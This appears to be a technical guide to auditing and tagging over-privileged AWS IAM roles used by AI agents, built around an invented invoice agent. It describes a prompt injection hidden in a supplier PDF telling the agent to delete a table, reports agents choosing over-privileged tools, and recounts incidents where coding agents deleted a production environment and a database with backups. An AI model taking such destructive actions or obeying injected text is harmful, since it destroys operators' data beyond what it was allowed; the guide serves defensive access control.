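# Finding and removing excess access in the cloud roles of AI agents

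## Agent roles and how they come to hold too much access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It might read a file, query a database, or call another model, then choose its next step based on the result. Companies often run agents in a public cloud, on computing services rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Nearly every step an agent takes there sends a request to the provider, and the provider must decide whether to allow it. AWS makes that decision through its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system.

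The model's judgement does not affect whether IAM allows a request. If an agent's role permits deleting a database table, an agent that misreads its task can delete the table, and so can an outsider who steers the agent. How much harm a mistake can do depends heavily on which permissions someone granted, often months earlier and for a different purpose.

### Roles, trust policies and permissions policies

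An agent role is the IAM role whose temporary credentials an AI agent uses to call cloud services. Agents on AWS usually get their permissions this way. AWS's *IAM roles* compares a role with an IAM user, an identity that belongs to one person. Both carry permissions, but a user can also have a password or access key that works until somebody withdraws it, while a role has no lasting credentials and isn't tied to one person. A caller assumes a role by asking AWS for a session, and AWS returns temporary credentials. These last at most 12 hours, or at most one hour if the caller used one role to assume another. During the session, the caller has the role's permissions instead of its own.

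Two kinds of policy define a role. The trust policy lists who may assume it. AWS calls these parties principals, and they can be users, other roles, whole accounts, AWS services that run code for a customer, or people authenticated by an outside identity provider. A permissions policy lists the actions the role may take and the resources it may take them on, and a role can have several such policies. Policies often contain wildcards, which are asterisks that stand for any action, resource or principal matching a pattern.

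Take an invented case, the invoice agent. Suppliers' invoices arrive as PDFs in one bucket of S3, AWS's file storage. The agent reads each PDF, calls one language model on Amazon Bedrock (AWS's service for using models) to extract the amounts, and writes a row to one table in DynamoDB, an AWS database. Now and then it also writes an archive file back to the bucket. Its role is left over from a pilot. Nobody has put tags on it, the labels that would name an owner or a purpose. This is its permissions policy:

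```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:*", "dynamodb:*", "bedrock:InvokeModel"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The role may do anything in S3 and anything in DynamoDB, to every bucket and table in the account, and may call every model. This is its trust policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
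      "Principal": {
        "Service": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com",
        "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:root"
      },
      "Action": "sts:AssumeRole"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `Service` line lets the agent run by naming Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents. The line below it names the AWS account of a contractor who built the pilot and has since left. The ending `root` denotes the whole account, so the company has trusted everyone in it. A user or role in that account still needs the account's permission to assume the invoice role, but the contractor can grant that at any time without asking the company.

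### How AWS decides a request

The starting point is refusal. AWS (2025) sets out the order in which its enforcement code then works through the policies, which for a role acting inside its own account comes to this:

1. AWS collects every policy that bears on the request and looks for a statement that denies it. One explicit deny settles the matter, whatever any other policy allows.
2. If the account belongs to an organisation, a group of accounts under common management, AWS applies the organisation's limits. Resource control policies limit what anyone may do to the resources in an account. Service control policies limit what the account's roles and users may do, whatever their own policies allow. Where such limits exist and don't include the action, AWS refuses.
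3. AWS looks at any policy on the resource itself. A bucket policy, for example, can let a role read the bucket even if the role's own policies never mention it.
4. AWS looks for a statement in the role's permissions policies that allows the action on that resource. If neither these nor the resource's policy allow it, AWS refuses.
5. AWS checks the permissions boundary, a ceiling that an administrator can attach to a single role. AWS refuses an action above the ceiling.
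6. If the caller passed a session policy when it asked for its temporary credentials, AWS checks the request against that too. A session policy narrows one session and leaves the role as it was.

The limits in steps 2 and 5 grant no access, though readers new to IAM tend to mistake them for grants. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose permissions policy allows her only to create IAM users. Her boundary leaves that action out, so her attempt to create a user fails. She can't use the services her boundary includes either, because her permissions policy doesn't allow them.

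A permissions boundary caps what the role's permissions policies can grant, but a resource policy in the same account can still give an individual session of the role a permission that the boundary omits. Anyone who relies on boundaries to contain agents therefore also has to check resource policies, such as bucket policies.

Suppose a supplier's PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to delete the table of supplier bank details. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in data in the hope that the model will follow it. If the model does follow it, the agent sends a request to delete the table, and AWS allows it. No policy denies the request, the company's service control policies don't restrict DynamoDB, the role has no boundary, and the session has no session policy. The role's permissions policy allows the deletion because `dynamodb:*`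 covers the action and `"Resource": "*"` covers the table. If that policy had allowed only writing rows to the one invoice table, the request would have failed at step 4, and the company would have had a log entry to investigate.

### What counts as too much

The principle of least privilege asks that a person or program have only the access necessary for the job. Over-privilege is whatever lies beyond that, and sets give a compact way to define it. Let P be everything a role's permissions policies allow, O what the organisation's limits allow, B what the boundary allows, and D everything that some policy explicitly denies. Leaving aside resource policies and session policies, the role's granted access is

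G = (P ∩ O ∩ B) − D

where a missing limit counts as allowing everything. If N is the set of permissions the agent needs, the excess is

E = G − N.

For the invoice agent, the two sides look like this:

| The agent's work | What it needs | What its role allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice PDFs | `s3:GetObject` on the incoming files of one bucket | Every S3 action on every bucket |
| Write rows | `dynamodb:PutItem` on one table | Every DynamoDB action on every table |
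| Extract the amounts | `bedrock:InvokeModel` on one model | `bedrock:InvokeModel` on every model |
| Write an archive file, occasionally | `s3:PutObject` on the archive files of the same bucket | Every S3 action on every bucket |

Reviewers can compute G from the policies, but they can't look up N, because it covers every legitimate task the agent might yet take on, and a log records only the tasks it has already done. The table's middle column can be filled in only because the example is invented. In practice, reviewers replace N with U, the permissions the role has used over some period, and treat G − U as the excess.

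Treating used permissions as the necessary ones causes two kinds of error. The first is removing a permission the agent needs but hasn't used recently. If the invoice agent last wrote an archive file five months ago and the reviewer looks at three months of logs, `s3:PutObject` appears in G − U, and removing it breaks the next archive run. The second is keeping a permission the agent uses but doesn't need. This happens more with agents than with conventional programs because the model chooses its own route. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 language-model agents over 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have worked. In the logs, these unnecessary uses look the same as necessary ones.

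Parkinson and colleagues also raise a point that complicates N. A general-purpose agent needs different access for different tasks, so any fixed set that covers all its tasks exceeds what each one requires. Their example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the code-hosting site, with a broad access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools on that repository, but the next request, to repair a failing build, requires write access. Even a well-trimmed role therefore carries some excess at any given moment, and trimming can remove only the access that no task needs. That is nearly all of the excess for the invoice agent, which always does the same four things, but it may be much less for a general assistant.

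A role can be too broad, stale or externally exposed, and each fault calls for different evidence. A role is too broad, or over-privileged, when E is not empty; the evidence is in its permissions policies and the record of use. A role is stale when nobody has used it for a set period, or when its agent or purpose no longer exists, though its permissions may be modest. A role is externally exposed when its trust policy lets someone outside the account or organisation assume it, regardless of how much the role may do. Outsiders can also reach a resource without assuming a role, because a resource's own policy can name a principal in another account, although AWS notes that the other account must also grant that principal access.

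The invoice agent's role is too broad and externally exposed. The agent uses it every working day, so it is not stale, and a search for idle roles would miss it.

### Four identities, and the one that the checks inspect

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of the company's design guidance for agents, distinguishes four identities that an agent can act under. The agent identity is a directory entry for that particular agent. The service identity is the agent role, which the agent's runtime assumes to call AWS. The transaction identity is a set of temporary credentials for a single call, and the builder can narrow their permissions with a session policy. The user identity is that of the person the agent is working for, if there is one, and is passed along as signed claims in a token that the target resource can check.

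Configuration rules are automated tests that mark a resource compliant or non-compliant. Access analysers work out who can reach a resource or which granted access goes unused. Both examine the service identity, using the role's tags, trust policy and permissions policies, and the provider's record of what the role has used. They don't cover the user's token or the session policy behind a single call.

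This leads to a predictable disagreement between security teams and builders. AWS recommends that builders issue credentials for 15 to 60 minutes with a session policy for each task. A team that does so may have a broad role but make only narrow calls with it, and will see a finding against the role as a false alarm. The team is right about its own calls, but the role stays broad for anyone else who can assume it, because nothing requires them to pass a session policy. In the invoice case, the contractor could leave it out.

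Even a role with well-scoped permissions may show users data they aren't entitled to see, if the database behind it ignores the user's token and checks only the role. Some builders make this worse by having the agent assume the user's own role instead of carrying the user's identity in a token. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that the agent then has all the user's permissions for the whole session, and that the logs no longer distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

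### How the excess builds up

Agent roles accumulate permissions because a missing permission makes a run fail with an error and somebody complains, while an unneeded one may cause no visible problem for years. Engineers working to a deadline are therefore often prompted to add permissions but not to remove them.

Agent roles often have too much access from the start. A builder who wants a demonstration running quickly doesn't yet know which actions the agent will call, so they grant `s3:*` instead of working out which ones it needs. AWS lists broad policies granted for convenience among the common mistakes with agent roles. Starter tools add to the problem when they create the role themselves, as with the default role for AgentCore.

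Agents also get excess access when they share a role. If three agents use one role, it must have every permission that any of them needs, so each agent also gets the permissions meant for the other two. The same happens with AgentCore Gateway, AWS's product for connecting agents to tools, because each gateway has a single execution role that must cover all the targets behind it. Shared identities seem to be common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Asked how an agent's identity is usually represented, 43% named a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated agent identity and 31% a human user's identity, with several answers allowed. On a separate question, 18% said that an agent's access normally follows from the agent's own permissions,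 and 23% said that it follows from the permissions of the person making the request.

Roles also gain excess access when people fix access errors. The agent gets a new tool, the tool fails with an access-denied message, and someone adds the permission, usually making it broader than necessary to avoid having to come back. AWS's guidance describes the result as "steady privilege creep that no single review catches". The habit is more dangerous with agents because, while a conventional program is almost always denied access due to a gap in its policy, an agent may have been following an injected instruction to reach a resource it shouldn't use. The two errors look alike, so an engineer who grants the permission without asking why the agent wanted it may give an attacker the access they were after. Requiring a person to approve each request helps less than one would hope, because people stop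 reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

Finally, roles outlive the work they were for. The pilot ends and the builder moves on, but the role stays because deleting it might break something. It may also be unclear who is responsible. In Baron's survey, 28% put security in charge of agent access, 21% development, 19% IT and 9% the identity team, while another 9% had no clear owner. AWS observes that companies that review agents' access tend to do so as often as they do for human staff, once a year or after an incident, though an agent's permissions can drift much faster as its builders add tools and change prompts.

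Most of this happened to the invoice agent's role. A contractor wrote the policy in an afternoon, using wildcards, and let his own account assume the role so he could debug it. The pilot worked, so the company moved it into production unchanged.

### How common it is

Most of the figures on agents come from surveys that vendors paid for. The best known is from a Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). The Alliance ran the survey online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. The question measures only whether professionals believe a general statement about agents. The survey didn't examine any actual roles, and 18% of respondents said that their organisation used no agents. The result also seems a little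 inconsistent with another answer, in which 57% were moderately or very confident that their agents had clearly defined identities and properly scoped access. Perhaps people think worse of agents in general than of their own.

Teleport (2026), another seller of identity products, goes further and ties excess access to harm. In December 2025, Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders for Teleport, at organisations with 500 or more employees. Among organisations with over-privileged AI systems, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% among those that limited AI to what the task required. Teleport's headline claim that excess access drives 4.5 times as many incidents is based on the ratio of these two rates. The incidents include ones that respondents strongly suspected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*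 describes the sample as American and reports that the survey's definition of AI systems included chat-based operations tools, compliance automation and incident detection as well as agents.

The lower figure rests on few incidents. Across the whole sample, 59% of organisations reported an incident. If every organisation belongs to one of the two groups, about 71% must be over-privileged to produce that average. That leaves some 59 organisations in the careful group, with about ten incidents among them. Three more incidents there would lower the ratio to about 3.5, but the gap is still far too wide to be due to chance.

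The Teleport survey doesn't establish that excess access caused the incidents. An organisation that has had an incident looks for causes and finds that its permissions are too broad, while one that has had none may never have checked. Organisations that use AI in more places also have more opportunities for an incident and more roles to get wrong. The same person answered the questions about access and incidents, and someone who says that their company follows good practice has some reason to say that it has had no incidents. The survey also found that the organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of less confident ones, but few people would conclude that reducing confidence would itself prevent incidents. It remains plausible that broad access makes incidents worse, because IAM stops actions that a role doesn't allow.

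Teleport also reports that 70% of organisations give AI more access than a person would have. Elsewhere, it compares access for the same task and reports that 19% give AI significantly more. These figures are also based on respondents' impressions.

Measured figures on excess access exist for identities other than AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis across several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts that test and publish code), which found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Both figures are based on actual permissions, not opinions. The 1% figure measures use, so it has the weakness described above, that some unused permissions will be for rare events. But rare events can't plausibly account for anywhere near all of the other 99%. Workflows are perhaps the most similar to agents, since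 they are also unattended programs with permissions that someone set once. The same people create agent roles under the same pressures, so there is no obvious reason why those roles should be much leaner.

### Two incidents

Unlike surveys, individual cases can show how a permission led to damage. The case that has drawn the most attention happened inside AWS.

In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to see their costs went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays the story, reports that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave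 them the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required. A senior AWS employee described at least two such production outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputes nearly all of the framing. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the event was extremely limited, affecting one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents",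 and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the documents were prepared for. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

Amazon blames the role and its critics blame the agent, but in both accounts the agent acted with more permission than anyone had meant it to have. Amazon is right that a person with the same role, or a badly written script, could have done the same. The agent may still have mattered, because an engineer asked to fix a problem in a live billing tool would probably not begin by deleting it. A role that is safe for an engineer with that caution may not be safe for an agent that lacks it. Outsiders can't tell how far the role exceeded the job, because Amazon's post-mortem is internal. Peer review adds a second person's check on a change but doesn't narrow the role.

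In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software, in nine seconds. The agent was running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, puts the outage at 30 hours. The agent's credential was a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to Crane of PocketOS, quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains. It also worked for everything else Railway's interface offers, including deleting storage volumes.

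In this case, both the access the token needed and the access it had are on record, and all of the damage came from the excess. Crane adds that nobody at PocketOS knew how much access the token had, that Railway gave no warning when they created it, and that they would never have stored it if they had known. This is the customer's account, and a Railway token is not an IAM role. On AWS, anyone who knows a role exists and has permission to read its policies can look up its access there.

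## Listing every agent role and requiring tags on it

Finding out that a role exists is often harder than reading its policies. IAM has no field that marks a role as an agent's, so an agent's role looks just like one used by a nightly backup, and a large company may have thousands of roles across many accounts. Somebody has to compile the list of agent roles, either by going through the agents and recording which role each one uses, or by searching the roles for trust policies that name an agent service. Each method misses some roles that the other finds, so it is worth using both.

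### Two lists and their differences

Bedrock can host an agent through Bedrock Agents, where AWS runs the cycle of model calls and tool calls, or through AgentCore, where AWS runs agent code that the customer supplies. Prowler's *Bedrock agent execution roles follow least privilege* (2026), a proposal for a new check in an open-source security scanner, gives `GetAgent` as the call for finding the role of an agent in Bedrock Agents. The call returns the role's ARN, the unique name AWS gives a resource, in the field `agentResourceRoleArn`. AgentCore has an equivalent call.

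```bash
# Bedrock Agents
aws bedrock-agent list-agents
aws bedrock-agent get-agent --agent-id <id> --query agent.agentResourceRoleArn

# AgentCore
aws bedrock-agentcore-control list-agent-runtimes
aws bedrock-agentcore-control get-agent-runtime --agent-runtime-id <id> --query roleArn
```

Each command covers one account in one Region, AWS's term for a geographical group of data centres. Roles are shared across the whole account, but each agent exists in a single Region, so searching only the company's main Region misses an agent that a developer tried out in another. Finding the execution roles of AgentCore gateways requires a similar query.

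A single command starts from the other end:

```bash
aws iam list-roles --query "Roles[?contains(to_string(AssumeRolePolicyDocument), 'bedrock')].Arn"
```

It returns every role whose trust policy contains the word "bedrock", which covers `bedrock.amazonaws.com` for Bedrock Agents and `bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com` for AgentCore. The result includes roles that no agent uses, such as those for Bedrock's model-training jobs. It also includes service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own operations and whose permissions only AWS can change. Their ARNs contain `/aws-service-role/`, so they are easy to filter out. Role names are a less reliable way to find agent roles. AWS's ready-made policy for AgentCore users lets them pass a role to the service only if its name contains `BedrockAgentCore`, but people with wider permissions can use a role with any name.

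A role that appears only in the second list has no agent in the Regions searched. Often somebody deleted the agent and left the role behind. The role is a candidate for removal once its usage record confirms that it is idle. A role that appears twice in the first list is shared by two agents. AWS ranks how companies handle agent identity on five levels. A dedicated role for each agent, with consistent naming and tagging, is at the second level, so a shared role is a basic fault by AWS's standard.

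Neither list includes agents that run on ordinary compute. If a team writes an agent in Python and runs it on Lambda, AWS's service for short programs, the role's trust policy names `lambda.amazonaws.com`, as do the roles of functions that have nothing to do with AI. These agents can be found through their calls to models. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, records calls to Bedrock models and the role that made them, so a list of roles that have recently called a model will include most of these agents. It will also include programs that only ask a model for a summary, and somebody has to sort the two by hand.

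Even that search misses agents that call another company's model with an API key, because those calls never reach AWS. It also can't distinguish an engineer's coding agent from the engineer when both use the same role, as happened with Amazon's Kiro. Asking each team may be the best way to find these agents.

### Five tags

A list goes out of date unless the facts about each role travel with the role. Tags do this reasonably well, since anyone who can read the role can read them. Five seem enough:

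| Key | What it holds | Later decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| `agent-id` | The identifier of the one agent that uses the role | Whether to delete the role, because a role whose agent is gone has no reason to exist |
| `owner` | A post or team in the staff directory | Whom to ask about a finding, and who must sign off the access |
| `purpose` | The agent's job, in a sentence | Which permissions the agent needs and which a reviewer can cut |
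| `risk-tier` | `low`, `medium` or `high` | How often to review the role, and which findings to fix first |
| `review-by` | A date, such as `2027-01-31` | Which roles are due for review |

Five tags fit within the six-key limit of the AWS checks described below. `purpose` is the tag that builders are most likely to fill with something useless like "AI agent", but it is also the closest thing a reviewer has to N, the set of permissions the agent needs. A value such as "copy amounts from supplier PDFs to the invoice table" lets a reviewer see at once that the agent doesn't need permission to delete tables.

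The `owner` tag should hold a job title or a team code, and anyone who needs the person's name can look it up in the staff directory. AWS warns against putting personal or confidential information in tags because many of its services, including billing, can access them.

Tags let someone who finds a wildcard in a role's policy see which agent it affects and whom to ask before removing it. They don't show how much access the role has, so a role with `risk-tier` set to `low` can still empty every bucket in the account if its policy allows `s3:*` on everything.

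### Refusing untagged roles at creation

The best time to demand tags is when somebody creates the role, since that person knows what it is for. A service control policy can make AWS refuse the request otherwise:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "NeedAgentId",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:CreateRole",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": { "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/agent-id": "true" } }
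    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeedOwner",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:CreateRole",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": { "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/owner": "true" } }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeedPurpose",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:CreateRole",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": { "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/purpose": "true" } }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeedRiskTier",
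      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:CreateRole",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": { "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/risk-tier": "true" } }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeedReviewBy",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:CreateRole",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": { "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/review-by": "true" } }
    }
  ]
}
```

`aws:RequestTag/owner` is the value of the `owner` tag in the request, and a `Null` test on it set to `"true"` matches when the request has no `owner` tag. AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources* uses the same pattern for secrets and virtual machines.

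Each of the five tag keys needs its own deny statement. AWS joins keys listed under one `Null` condition with AND, according to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. A single deny listing all five keys would therefore apply only when all five tags are missing, and it wouldn't block a role that has only a `purpose` tag. Separate statements work because one matching deny is enough to refuse a request.

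A user on the same site describes making this mistake in the thread *SCP Enforce Tags on resource creation fail*. They had put three tags under one `Null` and found that they could launch a virtual machine with any one of them. Writing a separate policy for each tag worked, but they needed six tags and AWS allows only five directly attached service control policies per account. The solution was a single policy with a separate statement for each tag.

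The policy the user finally posted applies the tag test to 20 actions, including `iam:CreateRole`. Another is `iam:CreatePolicyVersion`, which saves an edited policy. A `CreatePolicyVersion` request can't include tags, so the `Null` test always matches and AWS always refuses the request. A company that copied the whole policy could no longer edit its managed policies, and editing them is one of the main ways to reduce a role's access.

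The deny can also block deployment tools that add tags after creating a resource. AWS warns that its example for secrets is incompatible with CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building resources from a template, because CloudFormation tags the secret only after creating it. Before enforcing the deny on roles, a company should check in a test account that each of its tools sends the tags with the request to create the role.

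The deny rule also needs to check the value of `risk-tier`, or builders will invent their own tiers and the tag will be of no use. AWS's example for account creation uses one statement to deny requests with no `costcenter` tag and another to deny any value outside a short list. The same approach works for roles.

As written, the policy applies to every new role in the accounts it covers, including roles no agent will use, because a service control policy has no condition that checks who is named in the new role's trust policy. The simplest fix is to keep agents in their own accounts and attach the policy there. Some companies will prefer to limit the deny to roles under a path such as `/agents/`. Builders could then avoid the tags by creating the role under another path, unless a second statement stops them from passing roles outside `/agents/` to the agent services. That statement should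 match on the path, because AWS warns that using a role's tags to control who can pass it is unreliable.

### Reporting the gaps that remain

A service control policy does nothing about existing roles, so a company needs a configuration rule for those. The closest ready-made one is control IAM.24 in Security Hub CSPM, AWS's service for running security checks across accounts. According to AWS, an administrator lists up to six required tag keys, and a role fails if any of them is missing.

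By default, IAM.24 lists no required keys, so a role passes if it has any tag at all, even just `env=pilot`. Keys are case-sensitive, so a role tagged `Owner` fails a rule that requires `owner`. The service control policy above would have allowed that role, because AWS ignores case in condition key names. IAM.24 also checks only keys, and according to AWS's *Tag policies*, omitting a tag's value is the same as giving it an empty one, so an `owner` tag with no value should pass.

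The control can be enabled and still produce no findings. Security Hub runs IAM.24 on records kept by AWS Config, a service that tracks how resources change, and AWS says that controls of this kind produce findings only if Config records the resource type. Config leaves out IAM roles by default, according to AWS's *put_configuration_recorder*. An empty report may therefore mean that every role has its tags or that Config is not recording roles. A quick test is to create an untagged role in an account without the deny and see whether a finding appears.

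AWS rates the control as Low severity, so a team that works through findings by severity will reach it last. That order seems wrong for agent roles, because an owner has to act on every more serious finding on the role.

Config also has a managed rule called `required-tags`, but it does not cover IAM roles, according to the list of resource types in AWS's *required-tags*, though many guides recommend it for this kind of job. It also accepts six keys and, unlike IAM.24, can check their values, but only on resources such as the bucket and DynamoDB table that an agent uses. To check values on roles, a company has to write its own Config rule. That rule should run on a schedule as well as when a role changes, because a `review-by` date can pass without any change to the role.

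### Protecting the tags

Tags that anyone can edit will drift. Someone whose role is overdue for review can simply move the date. A second service control policy can reserve changes to the five tags for the deployment role, the one that the company's release system uses to create resources:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ProtectAgentTags",
      "Effect": "Deny",
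      "Action": ["iam:TagRole", "iam:UntagRole"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ForAnyValue:StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
          "aws:TagKeys": ["agent-id", "owner", "purpose", "risk-tier", "review-by"]
        },
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agent-deployment"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

AND is the right way to combine the conditions here, because AWS should refuse a request only when it touches one of the five tags and the caller is not the deployment role. The tag test ignores case because IAM treats `owner` and `OWNER` on a role as the same key. A case-sensitive test would let someone overwrite `owner` by setting `OWNER`.

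The right condition key to test is `aws:TagKeys`, which lists the tag keys in the request. The user in the forum thread tried to protect two tags on virtual machines with `aws:RequestTag` and `Null`, and found that nobody could delete any other tag either. A request to delete an unrelated tag doesn't include the protected ones, so the `Null` test matched it.

With both policies in force, only the deployment role can create roles in those accounts, because AWS requires the `iam:TagRole` permission to create a role with tags. Many companies want this because it sends every new role through code review. Companies that don't can exempt more roles from the second policy. Anyone who can assume the deployment role can rewrite the tags, so the protection depends on how well the company controls that role.

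### What tag policies add

AWS Organizations, the service that groups a company's accounts, also offers tag policies. These standardise tags, so that `CostCenter` doesn't also appear as `costcenter`, and can block a tag whose value is not on a permitted list. AWS's *Enforce tagging consistency* states that this enforcement does not cover missing keys and recommends service control policies for that. The enforcement does not apply to roles either. As of November 2025, AWS's *Services and resource types that support enforcement* listed six kinds of IAM resource, including policies and instance profiles, but not roles.

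That month AWS added a feature that does help with roles. *Validate and enforce required tags in CloudFormation, Terraform and Pulumi* (2025) announced that a tag policy can now name required keys, and that these three common tools for building cloud resources from code can check a deployment against them. Pulumi's *AWS Organizations Tag Policies* lists both IAM roles and Bedrock agents among the resource types Pulumi checks, so a company can require the same `agent-id` tag on both and match them automatically.

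The check has to be turned on separately for each tool. AWS's *Enforce "Required tag key" with IaC* says that CloudFormation users must activate it in every account and Region and choose whether it warns or blocks, while Terraform users need version 6.22.0 or later of the AWS provider. It has no effect on roles created by hand in the console. Its main value is that builders get a readable message about a missing tag before they deploy. The service control policy still applies to anyone who bypasses the tool.

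### How the scheme fails

The denies don't apply to every role. Service control policies don't restrict an organisation's management account, which pays the bills and administers the other accounts, so agents shouldn't run there. They also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS creates through a different action from `iam:CreateRole`. Service-linked roles will stay untagged, but this matters little because the company can't change their permissions.

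The denies can also lead builders who use the AgentCore console to share a role between agents. AWS says the console can create an agent's execution role for a user who has the `iam:CreateRole` permission. Where the denies apply, AWS refuses that request, and a builder in a hurry may pick an existing role from the console's list instead. That role has all five tags and passes IAM.24, but the tags describe another agent. Two agents now share a role, which is arguably worse than one agent having an untagged role. The sharing shows up only in the list made from the agents' side, where the same role appears twice.

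Errors in owner tags are harder to notice. If 200 roles all have `owner` set to `platform-team`, no one is likely to feel responsible for any particular role, and a request to justify the access of all 200 will get one careless approval. AWS also doesn't update the tag when an owner leaves or changes jobs. Comparing owner values with the staff directory each month finds values that no longer match anyone, and can flag values that cover more than a handful of roles.

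A rule that checks only a tag's format can't catch a false value. A builder who copies a template may leave in the previous agent's identifier. Comparing each role's `agent-id` with the agent that uses the role will catch this. A builder may also set `review-by` to 2099 to make the error message go away, so the rule should limit how far ahead the date can be. A false `purpose` or a `risk-tier` set too low will go unnoticed until someone who knows the agent reads it.

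### The invoice agent's tags

In the invented invoice case, the role existed before the company introduced these policies, so the deny on creation never applied to it. Both lists include the role because AgentCore reports it as the role of the invoice agent's runtime and its trust policy names AgentCore. If Config records IAM roles, IAM.24 marks it non-compliant because it has no tags. The `required-tags` rule might report on the agent's bucket and table but not on the role.

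The finding doesn't settle who should supply the tags, since the contractor who built the role has left. The finance systems team relies on the invoice table, so its lead takes the role on and gives the deployment team these values to apply:

```bash
aws iam tag-role --role-name invoice-agent-role --tags \
  "Key=agent-id,Value=invoice_agent-K7mQ2xWv9T" \
  "Key=owner,Value=finance-systems-lead" \
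  "Key=purpose,Value=Copy amounts from supplier PDFs to the invoice table and archive files" \
  "Key=risk-tier,Value=high" \
  "Key=review-by,Value=2027-01-31"
```

The tier is high because the agent reads documents written by outsiders and produces figures that the company bases payments on. To fill in the purpose tag, the lead has to find out what the agent does, including that it occasionally handles an archive file. With the tags in place, the role passes IAM.24, but both its policies are as broad as before.

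## Finding and blocking wildcard permissions

The invoice agent's role now has an owner and a review date, but it can still delete any table in the account. Anyone who opened its permissions policy would notice the wildcards, but a company with hundreds of roles needs software to find such policies. These tools differ in what they count as a wildcard and which policies they examine.

### Where wildcards appear

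Not every broad statement contains an asterisk. The policy elements `NotAction` and `NotResource` cover everything except what they list. Each statement below is valid on its own:

| Kind | Statement | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole service | `{"Effect":"Allow","Action":"s3:*","Resource":"arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"}` | Every action on one bucket's files, including deleting them and changing who can read them |
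| Action prefix | `{"Effect":"Allow","Action":"dynamodb:Delete*","Resource":"arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/invoices"}` | Deleting rows from one table, and deleting the table |
| Resource | `{"Effect":"Allow","Action":"s3:GetObject","Resource":"*"}` | Reading every file in every bucket in the account |
| `NotAction` | `{"Effect":"Allow","NotAction":"iam:*","Resource":"*"}` | Everything in AWS except IAM |
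| `NotResource` | `{"Effect":"Allow","Action":"s3:GetObject","NotResource":"arn:aws:s3:::example-payroll/*"}` | Reading every file outside the payroll bucket |

An asterisk can also stand for the principal in a trust policy, which matters for access by outsiders.

How much harm a wildcard can do depends on what it matches. `ec2:Describe*` mostly lets a role list virtual machines and their settings, while `s3:Get*` lets it read files. Some wildcards are necessary. The invoice agent can't know the names of tomorrow's PDFs, so even a well-written policy for it would need a resource pattern like `example-invoices/incoming/*`. All of these patterns can also grant more access over time, because a whole-service or prefix wildcard covers matching actions that AWS adds later, and `NotResource` covers buckets that don't exist yet.

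Policies that AWS writes contain wildcards too. AWS's *BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess*, a ready-made policy for people who build agents on AgentCore, allows `bedrock-agentcore:*`, prefixes such as `logs:Get*`, and `s3:GetObject` on every bucket in the holder's own account. The S3 permission is easy to miss in a policy named after AgentCore. AWS created the policy in July 2025 and had reached version 15 by February 2026. A role with the policy attached gets each new default version automatically.

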